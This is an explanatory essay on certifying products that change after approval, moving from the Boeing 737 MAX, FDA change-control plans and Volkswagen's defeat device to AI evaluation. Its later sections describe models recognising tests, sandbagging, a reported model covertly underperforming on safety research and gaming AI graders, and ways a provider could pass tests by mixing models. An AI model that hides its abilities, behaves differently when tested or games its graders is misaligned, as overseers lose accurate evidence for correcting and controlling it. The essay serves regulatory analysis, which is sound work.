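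Another warning came in December 2015, when an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that the stronger MCAS worked against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. Staff discussed the problem and concluded that they did not need to redesign the system to handle a faulty sensor. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage the fault with familiar techniques.

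### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor fitted the day before was giving false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. This was the response Boeing expected from pilots, and it worked, but the crew had needed a third pilot to suggest it. That flight's captain did not record the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked an important clue.

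The FAA then issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Aviation Week reported that the crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the force of the air made it hard to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

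### What investigators blamed

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of two safety assessments covering MCAS for its own staff, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last months before certification.

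A panel of ten aviation authorities and NASA found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact. Boeing replied that it had told regulators about MCAS's extension to low speeds and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. But the panel found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA also found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no breach of the rules.

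Investigators disagreed about whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts, who consistently said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects.

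The case against the old approval is strongest for crew alerts, because an exception let Boeing keep a system that did not meet the current standard. Some experts think a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. The case is weaker for MCAS, which had to meet current standards anyway because it was part of the change. A new certificate would not necessarily have made Boeing disclose the test pilot's slow response in the simulator, either. But the House committee argued that updating an old aircraft had encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small, separate addition.

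According to Courthouse News, Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" and made fundamental changes, and the FAA said it was already improving its oversight. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, almost 70 times the $280 million it might have owed Southwest.

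### The 2020 law and later reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires aircraft makers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. It also gives the FAA a say in which company employees do certification work on its behalf.

The law set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting approval when it passed. Congress exempted them in December 2022, but required Boeing to equip the whole MAX fleet with a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. The compromise kept the cockpits alike and dealt with some of the known dangers. It also showed manufacturers that Congress might extend a deadline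 if enough aircraft were waiting.

The law also led to a review of the changed product rule. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, made up of industry representatives and other specialists, began work in 2024 and issued its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* in July 2026. Its 28 recommendations include a clearer definition of "impractical", a way for the public to comment on exceptions granted on that ground, and a more thorough method for finding every area that a change affects. Public comment might have exposed the cost argument for the MAX's alerts before anyone flew on the plane.

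Another recommendation could weaken the rule. The FAA now considers how its standards have changed when it decides whether a design change is significant. The advisory committee would have it consider only how the aircraft has changed. That would be simpler, but a modest update to a very old design might then avoid current standards, even if they had advanced a long way. By mid-August 2026 the FAA had not put any of this into the rule. In June it separately proposed revising its airliner standards so that manufacturers would need fewer exemptions and special conditions, which it expects to make certification cheaper and faster without reducing safety.

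### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could also choose an accurate label that draws little attention. Suppose an AI office assistant can draft emails, and an update lets it send them. The developer might accurately call this an extension of the email feature, but a mistake could now reach a customer before anyone has read it. A reviewer would learn more by asking what the product can now do without a person's approval, and what happens if the information it relies on is wrong.

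Reviewing components separately could cause a similar problem. One team might approve the assistant's memory, another its web search, and a third the monitor that alerts a supervisor. They might all miss that a false search result could enter the memory, lead to dozens of bad emails and overwhelm the supervisor with alerts. The closest equivalent to the test Boeing never ran would be to feed the complete product false information while the supervisor is busy with ordinary work.

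Contracts are harder to deal with because customers have good reasons to want stability. A hospital might ask an AI company to pay compensation if an update forces it to retrain staff or repeat its own safety checks. That protects the hospital from careless updates, but the company would lose money whenever it admitted that a change was large. A regulator could ask to see such clauses and give less weight to the company's own classification of its updates. These predictions are drawn from one aircraft, whose case is better documented than those of most AI products are likely to be.

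Other parts of the story fit AI less well. Most AI developers have no decades-old approval to protect, and their older models lack the 737's long record of safe service. Few AI users need formal training before switching to a new version, so outside fields such as medicine, developers often have no training requirement to design around. Developers can withdraw a faulty update within hours, whereas the MAX was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. But an AI update can reach millions of people on its first day, and its failures may be harder to trace without an equivalent of the flight recorders that showed what MCAS had done.

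## Approving future changes in advance

An authority that approves some changes in advance can give makers such as Boeing less reason to make their changes look small. The FDA does this for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act has a looser version for high-risk systems.

### The update problem

Medical software that learns from data can improve as its maker collects more cases, or get worse as hospitals change their equipment. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) discusses "the update problem", which is whether a regulator should authorise only the version it examined or also let the algorithm adapt afterwards. Authorising only the examined version keeps a known product on the market but stops it from improving, while letting the algorithm adapt allows improvement but means that nobody outside the company checks the changes.

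Reviewing every update would avoid both problems, but it is slow. With a median 510(k) wait of about five months, a company that retrained its model every three months would finish the second update before FDA had cleared the first. The company would probably save its improvements for one large submission or leave the product unchanged.

In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), a device's maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan without asking FDA again.

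### How FDA's plans work

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA explains how to write one in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is advice rather than binding law. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), and recommends the same three parts:

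- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and explains whether people or software will make them.
- The *modification protocol* sets out, for each change, how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the results a new version must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

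A maker can plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind. It can also plan to support new equipment, such as another brand of scanner, or to improve results for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. All these changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA illustrates the limits of advance approval with a hypothetical program that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan lets the maker extend the program to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves, so either one would need a new submission.

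The maker must also follow the planned method. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan listed this change, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the measure of what counts as correct) from the one planned, so it needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan can break the law, and FDA can ask a court to stop the sales. Most changes to the plan itself also need review.

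A plan relies heavily on the maker checking its own work. For devices that need full approval, FDA must therefore refuse a plan if it finds that the maker's production methods or controls break FDA's quality rules. Under 510(k), FDA can refuse clearance over such a violation only if it could seriously endanger health.

Plans could also have sped up predicate creep, because a competitor might have compared its product with a version FDA had never examined. Congress prevented this by requiring competitors to use the version FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only once FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

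### Retraining an X-ray reader for new machines

In this invented example, a company sells software that checks adult chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA cleared it for two makes of X-ray machine, but hospitals have started buying two others. The company's plan contains these rules, whose numbers are also invented.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
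|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model to read adult chest X-rays from two more named makes of machine |
| Permitted data | At least 4,000 new images from five or more hospitals, including 1,000 from each new make |
| Fixed test set | 2,000 images from other hospitals, 500 of them showing a collapsed lung; an outside organisation holds them |
| Minimum accuracy | The 95% confidence interval must lie above 90% for sensitivity and above 85% for specificity |
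| Subgroup checks | Sensitivity no more than 5 points below the original version's overall figure for men, women, patients over 75 or any make of machine |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version within 24 hours if the software misses more than 15 of the last 100 confirmed cases |

Sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that the software finds, and specificity is the share of images without one that it correctly does not flag. A retrained version that finds 465 of the 500 collapsed lungs has a sensitivity of 93% and passes that part of the test. A version that finds 455 has a sensitivity of 91% and fails, because with only 500 cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 88%.

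The subgroup checks need more images than they might seem to. If only 50 of the collapsed lungs come from one new make of machine and the software finds 46, its measured detection rate is 92%, but the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. With 200 such images and the same measured rate, the range would be about 87% to 95%. A plan that requires subgroup checks without setting a minimum number of cases could therefore let through a version that works badly on one make of machine.

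FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original, to guard against gradual drift, and with the most recent version, to stop the company from undoing improvements that patients already have.

If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and not release it. But if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file, the company can test again. If the retrained model also recognises broken ribs, the company can't sell it for that purpose, because the plan covers only collapsed lungs.

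The rollback rule works only if hospitals tell the company which patients had a collapsed lung. The previous version also cannot read images from the new machines, so after a rollback, hospitals that own those machines would have to go back to reading images in the usual order. The company should tell them this in the plan, before they start relying on the update.

### Evidence on use

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, 977 of them since January 2023. How many included plans for future changes is harder to determine, but Almarie and colleagues found that only a minority of those authorised in 2024 documented one. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results. Makers can leave out trade secrets, so outsiders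 may be unable to check an update against the plan that allowed it.

One published example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its maker updated it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The maker used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that no subgroup did materially worse than before. This example shows that a company can use a plan to make a real update with serious tests, but it is only one product, and the tests measure accuracy rather than patients' health.

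There is less evidence about patients. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported that in September 2025 FDA was still asking the public how to measure AI devices' performance in ordinary use. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how makers should measure safety over time. It proposes continuous limits on measures such as the risk of very bad results, with less frequent review for systems that stay well within those limits. That would reward a stable product, but a hospital would first have to collect reliable outcome data.

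### The AI Act's version

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications under the AI Act if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation and adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes. A provider whose staff retrain the model by hand may be able to rely on the Act's general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

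FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas most providers of the Act's listed high-risk systems assess their own products and so approve their own plans. The system must still meet the Act's requirements after each change, and an authority can examine the documents later, but by then the provider may have released several updates under a badly written plan.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the breadth of the first assessment a "strategic choice" for providers. A provider that assesses many possible changes at the start does more work then, but can avoid reassessment later. How providers will choose is still unknown, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the high-risk duties until late 2027 or 2028. CERRE is a think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.

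A planned change can also cause problems in another company's product. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company retrains its program under a plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something slightly different, so the second program may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't changed. The first company could warn others before each update and test its program with the most common products that use its scores, but it may not know about every product that uses them.

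### How a maker could game a plan

FDA's plans are recent and partly secret, so the possibilities below are mostly predictions.

A company could write a broad plan, such as one to "improve image analysis", that would cover almost any change to an X-ray reader. FDA guards against this by asking for a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. If the company doesn't fix problems with the plan, FDA can authorise the device without it. International regulators also want plans to be "focused and bounded", according to IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). More thorough testing can support a wider set of changes, so a broad plan is not necessarily an abuse. But a broad plan makes the first review longer, and some of that work is wasted if the company never makes the changes.

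Even a precise plan would be easy to satisfy with a weak test set. The company might choose clear images from one modern hospital and leave out patients with other lung diseases. FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients and generally come from different sites than the training data, and it asks which difficult cases the maker will include. A fixed test set also gets out of date as hospitals buy new machines. A company could add recent images, but it should run the old and new versions of the software on both the original and updated test sets, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the software.

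*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance sets no standard for testing a language model that grades another system's answers. If a company trains its software to score well with such a model and then uses the same model to approve the update, the software may have learned to get high scores rather than to help patients. The paper proposes that makers get an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way. It acknowledges that much of the evidence is new and that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are practical.

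Repeated testing is harder to notice because each test may be sound. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests ten such models, each on fresh images, has about a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If it reuses the same images, its engineers can also learn what works on those particular images. FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this, but it does not recommend a maximum number of attempts.

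A plan could set that maximum and have the outside organisation that holds the images count the attempts. It could also make each test stricter. If the plan allowed ten attempts, a 0.5% chance of a lucky pass on each would keep the overall chance just below 5%. But a stricter test also rejects more good updates unless the company collects more images.

The exception for failures unrelated to the plan needs a safeguard too, since a company could blame every failure on a corrupted file. Someone outside the development team should confirm the cause before another test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lets an AI that judges studies pass a case to a human expert instead of answering yes or no. A plan could similarly send borderline updates to FDA instead of back to the engineers for another try.

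A company could also design its product around what the plan allows. It might submit a mediocre first version so that later ones have an easy standard to beat. FDA can prevent this by basing the required results on what patients need, not only on the first version's score. Engineers may also neglect better changes that the plan leaves out. In one of FDA's examples, a company retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the monitor can now predict this. Because the plan doesn't cover prediction, the company needs a new submission to offer it, and might decide not to make one. Quick reviews of changes to a plan would help. FDA says it would focus on the changed parts, and it sometimes allows a special 510(k), a route for changes to a maker's own device.

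### A plan for a general-purpose model

Medical devices built on general-purpose models already complicate advance approval. Such a device can change when another company updates the underlying model (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering responses that range from record-keeping to authorisation before the change, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one possibility. The discussion paper is not guidance, and some of its ideas for controlling devices after sale may need new legal powers (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026).

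A device maker that uses another company's model can't describe in advance how that company will change it. The device maker can test each new version before switching, but only while the old one remains available. If FDA required this testing, some makers might choose a model with downloadable weights that they can keep unchanged, even where a model hosted by its developer would give better answers.

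The developer of the general-purpose model would find such a plan even harder to write. The AI Act's exception for planned changes applies to high-risk systems, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose that could serve as a baseline. A regulator would therefore have to assess one version fully and then limit how much later versions could differ from it.

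For *capabilities*, the plan could cap gains on tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking, always measured from the fully assessed version. It could list permitted *tools*, perhaps allowing web search but not payments. For *autonomy*, it could limit how long the model works alone and which actions need a person's consent. This limit could draw on FDA's discussion paper, in which risk rises both with how far the software directs or takes an action and with the harm a wrong output could cause, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Such a plan might allow a model to book meetings alone but not to change medicine doses alone.

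The plan would also need a minimum standard for safeguards, such as blocking 95% of the dangerous requests in a secret, regularly renewed test set. The developer would also have to test these limits together, because small gains can be dangerous in combination.

Unforeseen abilities are the hardest part of approving changes in advance. The X-ray reader does one task, so its maker knows what to measure, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and its developer can set limits only for the dangers it has thought of. When FDA's hypothetical monitor became able to predict instability, the maker noticed and could decide whether to offer the new function. Users of a general-purpose model might discover a new ability before the developer does and start using it immediately.

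A developer could reduce this risk by giving outside testers time to explore each version without a fixed list of questions, and by releasing it to a small group first. The plan could also stop applying as soon as anyone finds a serious ability that it doesn't cover. These precautions would take time, so the plan would be most useful for modest updates, such as better translation or fewer refusals of harmless requests. A new model with much greater general ability would still need a full assessment, because its developer could not specify most of the tests in advance.

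## Making sure the tested product is the one people use

A maker that cannot avoid a test may still try to influence the result by submitting a product that behaves better in the test than it will for customers. The best-documented examples, some criminal and some legal, come from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The test takes place on rollers in a laboratory, where the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and hardly turns the steering wheel. The software detected this pattern from the wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the full emission controls during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen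 oxides, which damage the lungs.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The company admitted that its engineers had concluded they could not build a diesel that met the American limit and still appealed to enough buyers.

Volkswagen's software was written to detect the official laboratory test, so that test could not expose it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, then recalled the cars for a software update. It admitted what it had done only after California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and would not approve the next year's diesels without an explanation.

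American rules define a *defeat device* as a part or program that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect, with exceptions such as protecting the engine. A device can meet this definition without detecting a test. Some Volkswagen diesels in Europe met the nitrogen oxide limit only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C, a range that included the laboratory test temperatures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this was a defeat device, because much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year.

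### Legal ways to do well in the fuel test

European carmakers also had many legal ways to lower the official fuel consumption of a new car. They could test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, pump up the tyres, start with a full battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they measured. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia tests, estimated that in 2001 new European cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and that in 2015 they used 42% more.

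Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used fuel records from Dutch drivers to show that the gap between cars' tested and on-road fuel use widened sharply as the EU tightened its carbon dioxide rules. Buyers got misleading information about running costs, but preparing a car for a test is cheaper than improving it, and competition led carmakers to pass on much of the saving through lower prices. Buyers benefited overall under a wide range of assumptions. That calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else from emissions the rules were meant to prevent.

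If someone repeated the laboratory test outside, on a warm, flat road with the same tyre pressure and gentle acceleration, an optimised car would use about as much fuel as it did in the laboratory. A Volkswagen diesel would have polluted far more as soon as its software no longer detected the test. A carmaker that used the 4% reduction also told no lies, because the fuel test's rules allowed it, whereas Volkswagen hid its software and gave false explanations when regulators asked.

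Both practices made the official figure a poor guide to how cars performed on the road, so a regulator that only looks for fraud will miss much of the problem. Prosecution dealt with Volkswagen's software, but the fuel gap required a better test, and the EU began replacing the old one in 2017.

### One model, two scores

An AI model's test result depends on the test conditions. Testers must decide how much time the model gets for reasoning, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. They must also choose the *harness*, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. If a product sends some requests to another model, as GPT-5.3-Codex does, testers need to know which model answered each one.

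ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. It puts a model into simple, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal, and measures how efficiently the model solves them compared with people. The foundation tests some models with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses the company's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it no longer fits in the context window.

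| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The foundation publishes results from both a standard harness, which compares models under equal conditions, and an adapted one, which measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The gaps come from this difference in setup, and nobody cheated to produce them.

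The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with a single figure for each model, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. A law covering every model that scored above 75% would cover Fable 5.2 and exempt GPT-6.2 if it used the standard harness, but would cover both if it used the table. A law with a capability threshold therefore has to specify the harness as well as the score.

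Thinking time also affects scores, but how much depends on the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. More thinking did not always help, since it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

Even these small differences give a company some choice about what to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the model's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement and 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The foundation's table supports an innocent explanation, since the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two settings lower.

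OpenAI had argued for realistic test settings before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a common approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

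OpenAI's argument is better if the purpose is safety, because a regulator needs to know what the model can do for its users. But the developer's own settings may not reveal that either. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan its moves. The score rose to 95.35%. They ran the test themselves, on games anyone can study, and when a game went badly they reran it with more thinking time and kept the better result. Even allowing for that, outsiders got far more out of the model than its developer had with two settings.

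Safeguards change results as well. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% figure comes from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, so it does not show how often the protected product would do the same. Small changes in wording can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request without changing its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

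### Versions made for a leaderboard

In the ARC-AGI-3 results only the setup changed, but sometimes the tested model itself differs from the one people use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in its announcement but did not release. The version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

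Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters, and changed their policies. Meta had disclosed the experimental version, so it concealed less than Volkswagen did. But a customer who chose Maverick for its ranking would still have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

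In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, saying that they had been open about testing unreleased models and that it is not unfair to rivals when one company submits more versions.

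Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every version is equally good. If 27 identical versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes for the released version will gradually correct this, provided the site counts them separately from the earlier ones. A certificate based on one round of tests would not be corrected this way, so an authority should ask how many versions the developer tested and see all the results.

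### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, because tests often contain artificial details that real requests lack. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models in the study are now more than a year old.

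A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. It might behave more carefully than it does in ordinary use, which would make a safety test's results too optimistic. It might also perform worse than it can, which is often called *sandbagging*. In a test of dangerous abilities, a poor result lets the developer avoid further safeguards.

Models have recently shown signs of underperforming outside artificial examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses a finding that this model did worse on safety research than it could have, without making that plain. Mowshowitz (2026), in the later *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also warns of sandbagging in its successor and describes it as very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly. Skill at satisfying AI graders is a problem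 for any authority that uses one model to mark another's answers.

A model may also score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers used a poor harness, as ARC-AGI-3 demonstrated. These causes are hard to tell apart from deliberate underperformance, and none of the three shows that the developer wanted a low score. But a low score can still lead the authority to underestimate the product when deciding whether to approve it.

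### What the EU asks of evaluators

Samwald and colleagues led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which addresses underestimation through rules on *elicitation*, the work evaluators do to bring out a model's full abilities. They can improve the instructions, add tools, allow more computation or fine-tune the model. At a minimum, if misuse is the concern, evaluators must match the skill and resources of the people likely to attempt it. They must also match the way the developer expects customers to use the model, including similar tools and surrounding software.

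These standards can lead to different tests. An office worker may ask a chatbot one question about a suspicious file, while a criminal group might run the same model for days with custom software and thousands of attempts. Evaluators would learn little about the criminals' use of the model from a test designed around the office worker. The Code also tells developers to reduce the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, including by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

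Evaluators also need access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and the Code provides for this. A model that refuses every question about explosives may still be able to answer them, and a filter that blocks the answers could fail or users could get past it. The developer's report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, and explain how scores differ between versions and setups. It must also include at least five random examples from each relevant test, which can show details that an average score hides, such as the model stopping after one attempt. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

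The Code calls for evaluation teams to have enough time, computing power and engineering help. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, developers may not train on the outside evaluators' test material without permission, which makes it harder to prepare later models for the same tests. Developers also may not punish evaluators who follow the rules for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

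Good elicitation takes substantial resources, and evaluators can't be sure they have done enough. The harness that took GPT-5.6 Sol to 95% appeared within weeks of the model's release, so an evaluator working before the release could not have copied it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. It does not set the size of the margin, so developers have to justify their own.

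### Passing by tossing a coin

A provider can pass some tests by switching between models that would each fail, and better elicitation cannot prevent this. Suppose diagnostic software must be right for more than 80% of men and more than 80% of women. Model A is right for 95% of men and 70% of women, and model B is right for 70% of men and 95% of women, so both fail. But if the provider tosses a coin for each patient to choose the model, the service passes because it is right for 82.5% of each group.

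Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out which requirements have this weakness. They imagine that a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the evidence from its tests. An ideal scheme would let every compliant provider expect to earn more than the fee, and no other provider to do so. They prove that such a scheme can exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant providers' results also counts as non-compliant. (The full theorem adds a technical condition about borderline cases, and shows that the two conditions together are enough.)

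Suppose the fee is 10 and no available licence would earn a provider of A or B more than 10 on average. Under any licence, the coin-tossing provider earns the average of what A and B would earn, so it cannot expect to earn more than the fee either. Yet the rule counts it as compliant, so the scheme should have let it in. An honest provider with one model that is right for 82.5% of men and 82.5% of women would produce the same pattern of results, so the scheme would wrongly keep it out too.

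The problem is less severe in practice, because an authority could collect thousands of results from each provider before deciding. It could then measure the accuracy for men and women, refuse A and B, and admit the honest provider. It would still have to admit the coin-tosser if it saw only the results. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Men and women as groups each get 82.5% accuracy, but a woman whose coin toss sends her to model A gets a model that is wrong for 30% of women.

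Rules about averages do not have this weakness, because a mixture always scores between the models in it. If the rule required more than 80% accuracy over all patients, a provider could not meet it by mixing two models that each scored 75%. But with equal numbers of men and women, model A would pass by itself at 82.5%. An authority that switches to an average to prevent mixing may stop protecting the people it was most worried about.

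Checklists usually have the same weakness as the rule about men and women, since a provider fails if it misses any one item. An authority can guard against this by prohibiting every mixture of failing results, but it then turns away some compliant providers. Singh and colleagues show that this approach can still work well for a carefully chosen requirement. In an experiment with bird photographs, they classed as non-compliant any model that judged a bird by its background, as well as mixtures of such models and random guessing. With an entry fee of 15, a model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum licence value of 250, while an ordinary one never recovered its fee.

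The analysis assumes that the authority cannot see inside the service. If the authority knew which model had produced each answer, it could test A and B separately and refuse both. Many companies send requests to different models for ordinary reasons, such as cost, so banning the practice would be excessive. But companies could record which model produced each answer.

### Checks after approval

The simplest precaution is to label both the test report and the product with a *version identifier* that covers everything affecting the result: the weights, standing instructions, thinking time, tools, safeguards and any other models the product can use. Meta once advertised a score from an unreleased version of Maverick. With these identifiers, customers could have seen at once that the tested version was not the one released. The developer should also keep a working copy of the tested version,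 so that if a later result is worse, an evaluator can find out whether the product or the test has changed.

An identifier is still only the developer's statement. To check it, an authority could use the product through ordinary accounts, just as the West Virginia researchers drove ordinary cars. Suppose a filter blocked 95% of dangerous requests in the official test, and the authority sends 400 similar requests to the public product. About 20 should get through if the filter is unchanged. If it now blocks only 90%, about 40 will, far more than chance would explain. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 94%, the authority would need roughly 4,000 requests. It would also have to vary the accounts and the wording, or the developer could learn to recognise the inspectors.

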